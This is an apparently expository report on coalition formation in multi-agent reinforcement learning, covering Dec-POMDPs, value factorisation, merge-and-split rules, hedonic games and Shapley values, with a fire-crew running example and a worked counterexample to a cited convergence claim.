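# Coalition formation in multi-agent reinforcement learning: how groups of agents split and merge

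## Agents, entities, subtasks and coalitions

Coalition formation in multi-agent reinforcement learning is the process by which a team of learning agents splits into coalitions, smaller teams that each work on one part of a shared job, and regroups when the job changes. Researchers in game theory and multi-agent systems study how best to divide a set of agents when the value of every possible coalition is already known. In machine learning research, the agents start without that knowledge and have to learn by trial and error what to do and with whom.

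Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues' survey of the game-theoretic work, *Coalition Structure Generation* (2015), describes coalitions as short-lived groups that agents form for a purpose and dissolve when that purpose no longer exists. Members coordinate with each other but not with outsiders, and usually no member ranks above another. Applications mentioned in *Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026) include delivery companies that share deliveries to cut transport costs and rescuers who coordinate an evacuation after a disaster.

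Firefighting is a common example, and a small version illustrates most of the ideas. Suppose four fire crews face two fires, one in a warehouse that takes at least three crews to put out and one in a shed that takes only one. If all four crews go to the warehouse, the shed burns down, and if they split evenly, they save only the shed. The best split is three crews at the warehouse and one at the shed, and it is no longer needed once both fires are out.

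### Learning from one shared reward

In reinforcement learning an agent observes its surroundings, picks an action, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts its behaviour so as to collect more reward over time. Its rule for picking actions is its policy. Many methods, Q-learning above all, get a policy indirectly: the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and then takes whichever action has the highest estimate. When a step brings reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, Q-learning corrects the old estimate:

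$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the new one, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to distant rewards.

Agents with a common goal usually all receive the same reward. The team of fire crews might get one point whenever a fire goes out, and a crew that didn't help gets the same point as the crews that did. The standard mathematical model of this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, lists its parts: a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a function that gives the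 probability of each next state, one reward function for the whole team, a set of observations for each agent together with their probabilities, and either a time limit or a discount factor.

At each step, all the agents act at the same time, and their combined actions (the joint action) move the world to a new state. "Markov" in the name means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the joint action. "Partially observable" means that no agent sees the state itself; a fire crew in the street sees smoke and perhaps another engine. "Decentralised" means that each agent chooses its actions using only what it has itself seen and done. A single observation rarely gives an agent enough information, so a good policy uses the agent's whole history of observations and actions. Amato notes that policies that use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily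 worse.

This makes the problem very hard. Suppose each crew has two possible actions and two possible observations, and the episode lasts four steps. A crew can then have any of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 observation histories, and a policy assigns an action to each, so there are $2^{15}$ = 32,768 policies per crew. Four crews together have $2^{60}$ joint policies, about a billion billion. Solving a Dec-POMDP exactly is NEXP-complete (in essence doubly exponential), whereas the single-agent problem with a fully observed state takes polynomial time. Nobody solves realistic cases exactly, and learning methods search for good policies without guaranteeing the best one.

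### A world made of entities

The plain Dec-POMDP treats the state as one undivided thing, which makes it awkward to refer to particular fires. *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (2018) divides the state into entities, each with its own features, written $s = \{s^e \mid e \in \mathcal{E}\}$. Some entities are agents, and the rest can be enemies, obstacles, goals or, here, fires. An observation mask $\mu(s^a, s^e)$ equals 1 if agent $a$ can see entity $e$ and 0 if it can't. The agent observes the exact features of each entity it can see and none of the features of the others. The mask depends only on the features of the agent and the entity, such as how far apart they are.

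With crews 1 to 3 at the warehouse and crew 4 out of sight at the shed, the mask looks like this:

| | Crew 1 | Crew 2 | Crew 3 | Crew 4 | Warehouse | Shed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Crew 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Crew 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Crew 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The ones line up with the coalitions here only because of where the crews are. If crew 4 moved to a hill from which it could see everything, its row would be all ones, but it would still be fighting the shed fire.

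*Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal, Schroeder de Witt et al., 2020) gives each entity a type, such as goalkeeper or outfield player, that stays fixed for as long as the entity exists. Agents always see themselves. No new entities appear during an episode, but an entity can become inactive, as when a unit dies in a battle, and it then stops affecting anything. The number and types of entities may differ between episodes. Because the state is a set, the order in which a program lists the entities should not affect what the agents do.

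The model so far has no separate jobs. *ALMA* (Iqbal, Costales and Sha, 2022), which trains a central controller to assign agents to jobs, adds them as subtasks. Each subtask $i$ has its own set of non-agent entities $\mathcal{E}_i$ and its own reward function $r_i$. That reward may depend on the state and actions of every agent, since any crew can in principle go to any fire. Together, the subtasks make up the composite task. In the simplest case the team's reward is the sum of the subtask rewards, but a designer can add other terms, such as a bonus when every fire is out.

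### Counting the divisions

An allocation sends each agent to one subtask. Four crews with two fires to choose from have $2^4 = 16$ allocations; in general $n$ agents and $m$ subtasks have $m^n$. Most of the sixteen are bad:

| Crews at warehouse | Crews at shed | Number of allocations | Fires put out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | warehouse |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | both |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | shed |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | shed |
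| 0 | 4 | 1 | shed |

Crews that chose by tossing coins would save both buildings one time in four.

A coalition structure divides the agents into coalitions so that each agent belongs to exactly one, without specifying what each coalition is for. Four agents have 15 possible coalition structures. *Coalition Formation and Combinatorial Auctions* (2014) sorts them by the number of coalitions: one structure with a single coalition (the grand coalition), seven with two, six with three, and one with four, in which every agent is alone.

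Each crew must go to one of the two fires, so only eight of the 15 coalition structures are usable. These have one or two coalitions, while the other seven have more coalitions than there are fires. Each usable structure corresponds to two of the 16 allocations, because its coalitions can go to the fires either way round. For example, the structure that puts crews 1, 2 and 3 together and leaves crew 4 alone succeeds if the trio goes to the warehouse but fails if it goes to the shed.

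Game theorists mostly work with structures. They assume a characteristic function $v$ that assigns each possible coalition $S$ a number $v(S)$, called the coalition value, and they score a structure by adding up the values of its coalitions. Finding the highest-scoring structure is called coalition structure generation. The value $v(\{1,2,3\})$ depends on which crews are in the coalition but has no input for a location such as the warehouse, so whoever defines $v$ for the fire crews must first decide which fire each coalition would fight.

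The counts grow quickly.

| Agents | Subsets of agents | Coalition structures |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 115,975 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1,382,958,545 |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ |

The middle column includes the empty set and also gives the number of allocations when there are exactly two subtasks. The last column holds the Bell numbers, which are listed up to 15 agents and beyond in *Bell or exponential numbers*, an entry in the online encyclopedia of integer sequences (OEIS). The figure for 24 agents comes from *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2014). *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025) calls this growth super-exponential, meaning that the count eventually exceeds $2^n$, $10^n$ or any other fixed number raised to the power $n$. An older paper, *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees*,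 puts the practical limit for listing every structure at about 15 agents. A modern computer can list the 1.4 billion structures for 15 agents, but not at every step of a training run with millions of steps.

If the crews are interchangeable, only the sizes of the coalitions matter, and the 15 structures reduce to five patterns: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1. Taguelmimt and colleagues organise their search around these patterns, which number only 1,575 for 24 agents. Real agents tend to differ, though, at least in their locations.

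### A model with coalitions built in

ALMA's model has subtasks but leaves it to a controller to say who works on which. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, write coalitions into the definition of the problem. (Their main contribution is nucleolus Q-learning, a method for sharing out credit.) They call the model an Entity-based Coalition POMDP, or EC-POMDP, and it consists of

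$$\langle S, N, A, P, O, \gamma, E, G, (E_g, A_g, r_g)_{g \in G}, R, CS \rangle$$

The first few symbols are familiar: states $S$, agents $N$, joint actions $A$, transition probabilities $P$, observations $O$, and a little later the entities $E$. The paper labels $\gamma$ the learning rate, but in its equations $\gamma$ does the ordinary work of a discount factor. The new part begins with $G$, the composite task, which is a set of subtasks. Each subtask $g$ has its entities $E_g$, a reward function $r_g$ and a set $A_g$ of actions that serve to complete it. $R$ is the total reward. Last comes the coalition structure $CS$, with one coalition per subtask:

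$$C_g = \{\, i \in N : a_i \in A_g \,\}$$

The coalition for subtask $g$ contains exactly those agents whose current action serves $g$. Each agent must belong to exactly one coalition.

Membership therefore depends only on what an agent is currently doing. A crew belongs to the warehouse coalition because it is hosing the warehouse, regardless of its orders or what it will do next, and it can change coalition from one step to the next. A major advantage of this definition is that an observer can determine membership from a recording. The definition works best when actions specify their target ("hose the shed", "attack enemy 3"). It works less well when a crew is waiting for water or driving down a road that leads to both fires, because it requires the crew to belong to exactly one coalition but gives no rule for deciding which.

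How agents group into coalitions also depends on what counts as a subtask. Li and colleagues define a subtask as the smallest unit for which the environment gives reward. The three warehouse crews therefore form one coalition if the designer gives reward per fire, but might form three if the reward is per floor of the warehouse.

In the EC-POMDP, all agents start in the grand coalition. As they identify subtasks, it splits into smaller coalitions, each working on its own subtask. When the subtasks are done, the small coalitions merge back into a grand coalition that finishes the composite task. In the fire crew example, four engines leave one station together and discover two fires. Three engines go to one fire and one goes to the other, and all four reunite afterwards.

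Li and colleagues introduce this cycle as an assumption of the model. It doesn't follow from the listed symbols. The same states, rewards and transition probabilities are compatible with a team that starts out divided because its members start in different places, one that never comes back together, or one that never splits and loses the shed. The opening stage also fits the formula a little awkwardly, because a grand coalition exists only when every agent's action serves the same subtask, and it is hard to say which subtask that would be before the crews have found any fire. Experiments are needed to show whether trained agents go through the cycle.

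### Training together, acting apart

Agents in such a world can learn as a team, with the whole team treated as a single agent that picks joint actions. With five actions per crew, four crews have 625 joint actions and ten crews have nearly ten million, and the team needs perfect communication whenever it acts. At the other extreme, each agent can learn alone and treat its teammates as part of the environment, but that environment keeps changing as the teammates learn.

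The most common arrangement, centralised training for decentralised execution, lies between the two. During training, typically in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use any information, including the true state and every agent's history. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own history alone. Amato observes that nobody has formally defined this arrangement, and takes it to cover any training that uses information unavailable at execution.

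A popular way to do it is value factorisation, in which the algorithm learns an estimate of the team's return but builds it from one estimate per agent. Value decomposition networks (VDN), from 2017, simply add:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is agent $i$'s history and $a_i$ its action, and the bold letters denote the joint history and joint action of all agents. Training compares the sum with the shared reward and updates all the individual networks at once. Because the total is a sum, each agent can help maximise it by maximising its own term, without considering what the others do. This replaces one search through ten million joint actions with ten searches through five actions each.

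QMIX keeps that convenience with a weaker requirement. As Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain, it is enough that the total never falls when one agent's estimate rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

A small mixing network combines the agents' individual value estimates using only non-negative weights, so raising one agent's estimate never lowers $Q_{tot}$. This guarantees that if each agent picks the action it estimates to be best, the resulting joint action is also the best according to $Q_{tot}$. Another set of networks computes the weights from the true state, so the way the estimates are combined can change with the situation. The agents don't need the mixing network after training.

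Rashid and colleagues use games in which two agents each pick A or B to show what each method can and can't represent. If the team earns 0 when both pick A, 8 when both pick B, and 1 when they differ, VDN can't represent the payoffs. It adds one value per agent, which would require the two matching outcomes to have the same total payoff as the two mismatched ones, but the totals are 8 and 2. QMIX can represent this game because B is the better choice whatever the partner does. If the payoff for both picking A is 2 instead of 0, each agent should match its partner's choice. No single ranking of the two actions is then right for both of the partner's choices, so QMIX can't represent this game either.

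Dividing a team causes this problem. Suppose the four crews choose their fires simultaneously and the team scores a point per fire put out. If two of the other crews go to the warehouse and one to the shed, crew 4 should go to the warehouse. If all three others go to the warehouse, it should go to the shed. In both cases, that choice scores two points instead of one. Because crew 4's best choice depends on what the others choose, neither a sum nor a monotonic mixture can represent the values of all 16 allocations correctly. The crews can still split well if they end up with the right preferences, for instance with three preferring the warehouse and one the shed, even when the estimates for other allocations are wrong. Crews that can see each other drive off also have more information than crews that choose blind. Still, it would be optimistic to expect the factorisation alone to produce a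 good split.

Li and colleagues test their method on two widely used benchmarks. In predator-prey, a team of learning predators chases fleeing prey, and at least two predators must act together to make a capture. Their version has eight predators and four prey, and the whole team receives 10 points for each capture. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Rashid and colleagues describe, two sides fight a small StarCraft II battle. Each unit on one side has its own learning agent that sees only the area near the unit, while the game's built-in program controls the enemy. The agents earn rewards for damage, kills and, above all, victory. One map has three Stalkers fighting five Zealots.

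Neither benchmark labels its subtasks, so researchers decide what counts as one. Each prey or each enemy unit is a natural choice, and Li and colleagues treat units that attack the same enemy as a coalition.

### Groups that are not coalitions

Papers on multi-agent learning often use "group", "team", "cluster" and "sub-team" for sets of agents that aren't defined by what the agents are working on. From here on, a group is any set of agents that a learning algorithm handles together, for example by giving them one value function or one set of network weights. A coalition is a set of agents currently working on the same subtask. A group can also be a coalition, and some methods try to make the two match, but neither implies the other.

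Randomised factorisation, the 2020 method of Iqbal and colleagues, illustrates the difference. At the start of each training episode, it randomly splits all agents and other entities into two groups for the whole episode. Using masks much like the observation mask above, it computes two estimates for each agent, one based only on entities inside the agent's group and one based on those outside it. It then trains the mixture of all these estimates to predict the team's return. This is meant to teach agents which parts of a scene they can ignore. A random split might put crews 1 and 4 in a group with the shed, and crews 2 and 3 in a group with the warehouse, even though crews 1, 2 and 3 are all fighting the warehouse fire. No crew changes what it is doing because of the split, and the trained agents don't use the random groups when they act.

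Agents in cooperative learning very often share one network. The whole team is then a single group in terms of its weights, but its members can still behave differently because they have different histories. For example, all four crews could use identical weights while three save the warehouse and the fourth saves the shed.

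## Rules for splitting and merging when coalition values are known

A team that knows the value $v(S)$ of every possible coalition could in principle list all the coalition structures and pick the best. It is cheaper to start from any structure and improve it one step at a time. Apt and Witzel (2007), in *A Generic Approach to Coalition Formation*, study two kinds of step. A merge replaces several coalitions with their union, and a split does the reverse. In the simplest version, the team takes a step only if it strictly raises the total value. Coalitions $T_1, \dots, T_k$ merge if

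$$v(T_1 \cup \dots \cup T_k) > \sum_{j=1}^{k} v(T_j)$$

and their union splits back into them if the inequality runs the other way. If the two sides are equal, nothing happens. The team's other coalitions don't affect the comparison, because their values are the same before and after.

Every step raises the total, so the team can never return to an earlier structure. Since there are finitely many structures, the process must stop. Four agents can form 15 structures, so they can take at most 14 steps.

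The process need not stop at the best structure, though. Apt and Radzik's *Stable partitions in coalitional games*, an earlier paper on the total-value version, gives a four-agent game in which agents 1 and 2 together are worth 1, agents 1 and 3 together are worth 2, and every other coalition is worth nothing. Suppose all four start alone. If 1 and 2 merge first, the total is 1 and no further merge or split raises it, even though merging 1 and 3 first would have given a total of 2.

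Another of their games has three agents. The pair $\{1,2\}$ is worth 3, and any other coalition is worth its number of members. The structure $\{1,3\},\{2\}$ has a total of 3. Splitting $\{1,3\}$ or merging everyone leaves the total at 3, so the structure doesn't change. Agent 1 could raise the total to 4 by leaving agent 3 and joining agent 2, but that move is neither a merge nor a split. The team could reach $\{1,2\},\{3\}$ by splitting first and then merging, but the rule doesn't allow the split because it doesn't raise the total.

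One remedy is to add more kinds of step. Apt and Radzik consider transfers, in which some members of one coalition move to another, and exchanges, in which two coalitions swap members. With a fourth agent in the last game, a team divided as $\{1,3\},\{2,4\}$ can't improve by any transfer, but swapping agents 2 and 3 raises the total from 4 to 5. They then build larger games in which a single exchange isn't enough either. They suspect that only a rule that lets agents move directly to any better structure would work in every case, but finding such a structure is the original search problem.

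Apt and Witzel prove that every sequence of merges and splits ends at the same structure $P$ if $P$ meets two conditions. Within each coalition of $P$, any two separate sets of members must be worth strictly more together than apart. And any set of agents that cuts across the coalitions of $P$ must be worth strictly less than the pieces into which $P$ divides it. Apt and Radzik give the example of shops that buy transport together. If deliveries cost less per shop when more shops in one city share them, and always less within a city than across cities, the shops end up grouped by city, even if they start grouped by retail chain.

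These conditions make $P$ the only structure with the highest total, which rules out most teams of interchangeable agents. If the best division of four identical fire crews is three and one, for example, there are four equally good ways to choose the crew that works alone.

Merge and split rules can also use standards other than total value. *Game Theory for Signal Processing in Networks* (2015), a survey of methods for communication networks, describes these rules as the most popular approach in that field, often used with the Pareto order, under which coalitions merge or split if at least one agent gains and no agent loses. The Pareto order requires a payoff for each agent as well as a value for each coalition. Apt and Witzel show that the process still stops under any standard that is transitive, never ranks a structure above itself, and ranks two structures the same way when the same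 unaffected coalitions are added to both. Their proof uses one standard for both merges and splits, so every step improves the structure by that standard.

### Agents that move one at a time

In a hedonic game, each agent cares only about who else is in its coalition, and it moves for its own benefit. Zech and Bullinger (2025), in *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games*, study what happens when agents keep making such moves. Write $\pi(i)$ for agent $i$'s coalition in structure $\pi$, and $u_i$ for its utility. The structure is Nash stable if

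$$u_i(\pi(i)) \ge u_i(C \cup \{i\}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every } C \in \pi \cup \{\emptyset\}$$

In words, no agent would be strictly better off joining another existing coalition or being alone. An agent can move without the consent of the agents in the coalition it leaves or the one it joins.

Selfish moves can avoid the trap in the three-agent game above. If each coalition divides its value equally, agent 1 gets 1 in $\{1,3\},\{2\}$ but would get 1.5 by joining agent 2, so it moves and the team reaches the best structure.

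Letting each agent move whenever it gains can lower the total value and keep coalitions from settling. For example, two agents might be worth 10 together, while agent 1 is worth 6 alone and agent 2 is worth nothing alone. If they split the value equally, each gets 5. Agent 1 leaves to get 6, and the total falls from 10 to 6. Agent 2 then rejoins agent 1 to get 5 instead of 0, and agent 1 leaves again. This cycle never ends because the game has no Nash-stable structure. Under the total-value rule, which allows only changes that raise the total, the agents would merge once and stay together.

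Requiring consent helps with this. Under individual stability, an agent can't join a coalition if a member there would be worse off. In the two-agent game, agent 1 would then refuse agent 2, and both would stay alone with a total of 6. A stricter rule, contractual individual stability, also gives a veto to the members left behind. Zech and Bullinger note that it is the only standard notion based on single-agent moves that guarantees a stable structure exists. Reaching such a structure can still be slow. In the games they consider, an agent's utility is the sum of the numbers it assigns to its companions. If all agents start alone, a short sequence of permitted moves always leads to a stable structure, but agents that take permitted moves in an arbitrary order may need exponentially many.

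Selfish moves must eventually stop if any two agents assign the same number to each other. An agent's gain from moving then equals the rise in the sum of these numbers over all pairs of agents that share a coalition. Every selfish move therefore raises the same total, so the moves stop for the same reason that merges and splits do. *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2026) notes that Bogomolnaia and Jackson used an argument of this kind to show that games with symmetric values always have a Nash-stable structure.

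Teams that learn from one shared reward have no private preferences of this sort. A fire crew that receives the team's score has reason to prefer some companions over others only if the team does better with them. To apply a hedonic game, a designer has to invent a payoff for each agent, and the two-agent example shows that a seemingly harmless choice, such as equal shares, can leave the team worse off.

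### The Shapley value

The Shapley value is a more careful way to divide a coalition's value among its members. Suppose the members of $S$ arrive one at a time in random order. Each agent gets credit for the change in value at the moment it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders:

$$\varphi_i(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S,\; i \in T} \frac{(|T|-1)!\,(|S|-|T|)!}{|S|!}\,\bigl[v(T) - v(T \setminus \{i\})\bigr]$$

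The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which the agents present just after $i$ arrives are exactly $T$. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) states Shapley's theorem that this is the only division with the following four properties. The members' payoffs add up to $v(S)$. Two agents that contribute the same to every coalition get the same payoff. An agent that never contributes anything gets nothing. When two games are added together, each agent's payoff is the sum of its payoffs in the two games. Game theorists also use other solutions, such as the core and the nucleolus.

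Here is a game with three agents. Each is worth 0 alone, and the other values are

$$v(12) = 6, \quad v(13) = -30, \quad v(23) = 0, \quad v(123) = 9$$

where $v(12)$ is short for $v(\{1,2\})$. Agents 1 and 3 do great damage together unless agent 2 is there as well. The six orders of arrival give these credits:

| Order of arrival | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
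| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 39 | −30 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | −30 | 39 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | −1 | 14 | −4 |

Agents 1 and 3 have negative Shapley values, although the full team does worse without either of them. The team's value falls from 9 to 6 if agent 3 leaves, and to 0 if agent 1 leaves. The negative values come from the two joining orders in which agents 1 and 3 form a pair before agent 2 joins. A Shapley value averages an agent's contribution over all the orders in which the team could have formed, so it can differ from what the team would lose if the agent left now.

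### Splitting for fairness, merging for value

Zhu and Han (March 2026) propose a procedure that uses Shapley values to decide on splits and total value to decide on merges. They interpret a negative Shapley value as inefficiency for which that agent is responsible. One round goes as follows:

1. For each coalition $S$, compute the Shapley value of every member, using only the values of $S$ and its subsets.
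2. Expel every member whose Shapley value is negative. Each expelled agent becomes a coalition of its own.
3. Recompute the Shapley values among the members that remain. If none is negative, they stay together; otherwise, they all separate into single agents.
4. If no coalition needed to split, look for two coalitions $A$ and $B$ with $v(A \cup B) > v(A) + v(B)$, and merge them.

The third step must recompute the values because each agent's value depends on which other agents are in the coalition. An agent with a positive value in the full coalition may have a negative value once the expelled agents are gone.

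Zhu and Han call a structure Shapley-fair if no agent has a negative Shapley value in its own coalition, and merge-stable if no merge would raise the total. They claim that the procedure reaches a structure with both properties in finite time, provided that no single agent has a negative value alone. Their proof uses a measure of progress with two parts:

$$\mathcal{V}(\Pi) = \bigl(-\Psi(\Pi),\; \Phi(\Pi)\bigr)$$

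Here $\Psi(\Pi)$ is the unfairness of structure $\Pi$, the sum of the absolute values of all negative Shapley values, and $\Phi(\Pi)$ is its total value. The comparison is lexicographic, so a structure with less unfairness always ranks higher, and total value decides only between structures with equal unfairness.

The argument is that no step lowers this measure and every merge raises it. Since there are finitely many structures, the measure must eventually stop changing. According to the formal theorem, the team then either stays at one structure that is fair and merge-stable, or cycles through structures that all have the same unfairness and total value. The paper's abstract mentions only convergence, so the possibility of cycling already makes the theorem weaker than the abstract's claim.

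Zhu and Han illustrate the procedure with ten agents, four of them more productive than the rest. The productive agents have higher individual values, coalitions of only productive agents generate a growing surplus, and any coalition that contains all four gets a bonus. From a random starting structure, a single split expels every agent with a negative Shapley value. This leaves agents 2, 3 and 4 together and the other seven alone, and the structure does not change afterwards.

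This is weak evidence for the theorem, since the run contains no merges and so doesn't test how merging affects fairness. Zhu and Han also shift the game's values upwards so that no single agent has a negative value. This can change the signs of the Shapley values or the incentives to merge, although they state that it changes neither. Adding the same constant to every coalition makes merging less attractive, because two coalitions get the constant twice and their union gets it once. Adding a constant per member doesn't affect the incentives to merge, but it raises every Shapley value by that constant, which can turn a negative one positive.

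### A team that never settles

The proof depends on how splits and merges affect each part of the measure. Zhu and Han state that splitting never lowers total value and that merging leaves unfairness unchanged. The three-agent game above meets their condition, since each agent alone is worth 0, but it contradicts both statements. The game and the calculation below were worked out for this report and are not in their paper.

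The full team has a total value of 9, but agents 1 and 3 have negative Shapley values. The split expels them both, which leaves all three agents alone with a total value of 0. Agents 1 and 2 then merge, because they are worth 6 together. Each has a Shapley value of 3, so there is no reason to split. Agent 3 can now merge with them, because 9 is more than 6. This brings back the full team, and the cycle starts again.

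No other starting point helps, as a check of all five structures shows:

| Structure | Total value | Unfairness | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | 9 | 5 | splits into single agents |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 0 | 0 | 1 and 2 merge |
| {1,2}, {3} | 6 | 0 | merges into the full team |
| {1,3}, {2} | −30 | 30 | splits into single agents |
| {2,3}, {1} | 0 | 0 | merges into the full team |

Two of the five structures have positive unfairness, and each of the other three has a merge that raises the total. No structure is both fair and merge-stable, so no procedure can find one.

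Of the two false statements, only the one about merging breaks the proof. Unfairness comes before total value in the measure, so when agent 3 joins the other two and unfairness rises from 0 to 5, the measure falls even though the total value rises. The proof doesn't need the statement about splitting, because splitting the full team still counts as progress. It lowers the total from 9 to 0 but removes all the unfairness.

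One of the theorem's assumptions is that the measure never falls, and Zhu and Han rely on an earlier lemma to show that this always holds. The three-agent game disproves the lemma, so the general claim of convergence is false, and the theorem applies only to games for which the assumption is established another way. In games where the assumption holds, the result is stronger than Zhu and Han state. Every split and every merge raises the measure, so a team whose measure has stopped changing can't split or merge, and the cycles that the theorem allows for can't occur.

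The problem remains under either reading of the merge phase. In the theorem, one update consists of a split phase followed by a merge phase. If the merge phase makes only one merge, the agents alternate between the full team and $\{1,2\},\{3\}$, and the measure changes each time. If the merge phase continues until no merge is left, a full team splits and then re-forms through two merges within the same update. The full team then appears to be a resting point, but it is unfair, and the theorem rules out unfair resting points.

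A similar loop can occur without a negative coalition value like −30. Let agents 1 and 2 be worth 12 each alone and 25 together. Agent 3 is worth nothing alone, and any pair that includes it is also worth nothing, but all three together are worth 26. Agent 3's Shapley value in the full team is about −3.7, so the split expels it. Agents 1 and 2 stay together, and agent 3 rejoins them because 26 is more than 25. Again, none of the five structures is both fair and merge-stable. An agent that hinders small coalitions but adds a little to a large one seems plausible in practice.

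The underlying problem is that the procedure splits by one standard and merges by another, so Apt and Witzel's proof doesn't cover it. One repair would be to allow a merge only if no member of the new coalition has a negative Shapley value. Merges could then never add unfairness, so every step would raise the two-part measure and the process would have to stop. In the first three-agent game, it would stop at $\{1,2\},\{3\}$ with a total of 6, although 9 is available.

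The Pareto order also stops the cycle if each agent's payoff is its Shapley value. Agent 1's payoff would fall from 3 to −1 if agent 3 joined, so $\{1,2\},\{3\}$ is stable. But if all the agents start in one coalition, they stay in it, because agent 2 gets 14 there and would get less after any split. The outcome therefore depends on the starting coalitions, and agents 1 and 3 may be stuck with negative payoffs.

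### What the rules take for granted

All these rules assume that a coalition's value doesn't depend on what other agents do. Serrano points out that, under the standard definition of a cooperative game, outsiders can't prevent a coalition from obtaining its value. This assumption can fail for fire crews. Suppose each coalition fights one fire, and each fire put out is worth one point. One crew can save the shed, so a lone crew is worth 1, and no larger coalition is worth more. Four lone crews then have a total value of 4, and the total-value rule splits any larger coalition until every crew is alone. But there is only one shed, so the four crews save it while the warehouse burns down. The team scores 1 point instead of the 2 it would have scored with the three-and-one split.

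The values also have to stay fixed. The proof that merging and splitting must stop relies on the total value rising at every step, so it applies only between changes in the values. Once the shed fire is out, the crew there is worth more at the warehouse, and the team should regroup even if this takes it back to a structure it has already left. Changing coalition must also be free, as Apt and Radzik explicitly assume for their shops. A crew that has to drive across town loses time that $v$ doesn't include.

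Finally, applying the rules requires the values of many coalitions that never form. To compute the Shapley values in a coalition of ten agents, Zhu and Han's procedure needs the values of all 1,023 non-empty subsets. Under the total-value rule, confirming that no split of those ten agents would help can require comparing 115,974 alternative divisions. In the first three-agent game, the pair $\{1,3\}$ never appears in the cycle, yet its value of −30 is the reason the full team keeps breaking up. If $v$ is a formula, finding such a value takes almost no computation, but a learning team might have to send agents 1 and 3 out together many times, and take losses, to find it.

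Even when agents are easy to query, their answers may be unreliable. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, had language models choose which coalition to join in a hedonic game. They prove that a Nash-stable structure exists, and that moves by single agents lead to it, if three conditions hold. Every move that benefits an agent must also raise the total value, replacing a member with a more capable agent must never lower a coalition's value, and the agents must reliably tell better coalitions from worse ones. In their six-agent game, reliable choices would require an error margin below about 0.04 in value per member. They estimated margins of about 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3, both models from several generations ago, so the guarantee didn't apply. With ordinary prompts, the models reached a Nash-stable structure in 41.8% of cases. A prompt that led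 them through comparing coalitions raised this to 73.2%.

Zhu and Han leave the case in which agents must learn $v$ from noisy observations to future work.

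## Learning what coalitions are worth and searching for a good division

A team that doesn't know the coalition values can try coalitions and record the results. But ten agents can form 1,023 coalitions, each needs several trials because luck affects the result, and many coalitions will do badly. Learning about individual agents usually takes fewer trials. If one agent proves skilled at a job, that is evidence about all 512 coalitions that contain it.

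Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making in Repeated Coalition Formation under Uncertainty*, turn this idea into a reinforcement learning method, using a model they first proposed in 2004. Every agent has a type, which summarises its abilities. Agent $i$ knows its own type and holds a belief $B_i$ about the others, which gives a probability to each combination of types they might have. A coalition $C$ picks a joint action $\alpha$, and an outcome $o$ follows with a probability that depends on the members' types $t_C$. The coalition then earns a reward $R(o)$, which the members divide as they agreed beforehand. Agent $i$'s estimate of what $C$ can earn on its next job is

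$$V_i(C) = \max_{\alpha} \sum_{t_C} B_i(t_C) \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid \alpha, t_C)\, R(o)$$

The maximum is outside the sum over types because the coalition must choose one action without knowing the types. If a crew should enter the building with a skilled partner but stay outside with an unskilled one, it can't count on making the right choice each time.

After the job, each member updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

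$$B_i'(t_C) = z \, \Pr(o \mid \alpha, t_C)\, B_i(t_C)$$

The constant $z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Agents see only what their own coalition achieved, so they learn only about agents they have worked with.

### When to try an unknown partner

Suppose crew 1 needs one partner for each of a series of jobs and gets 10 points for each success. It succeeds half the time with crew 2, which it knows well. It would succeed with crew 3 90% of the time if crew 3 is skilled and 20% of the time if not, and it thinks there is a 30% chance that crew 3 is skilled. Crew 1 therefore expects 5 points per job with crew 2 and 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.1 with crew 3. If it considers only the next job, it will choose crew 2 every time and never learn whether crew 3 is skilled.

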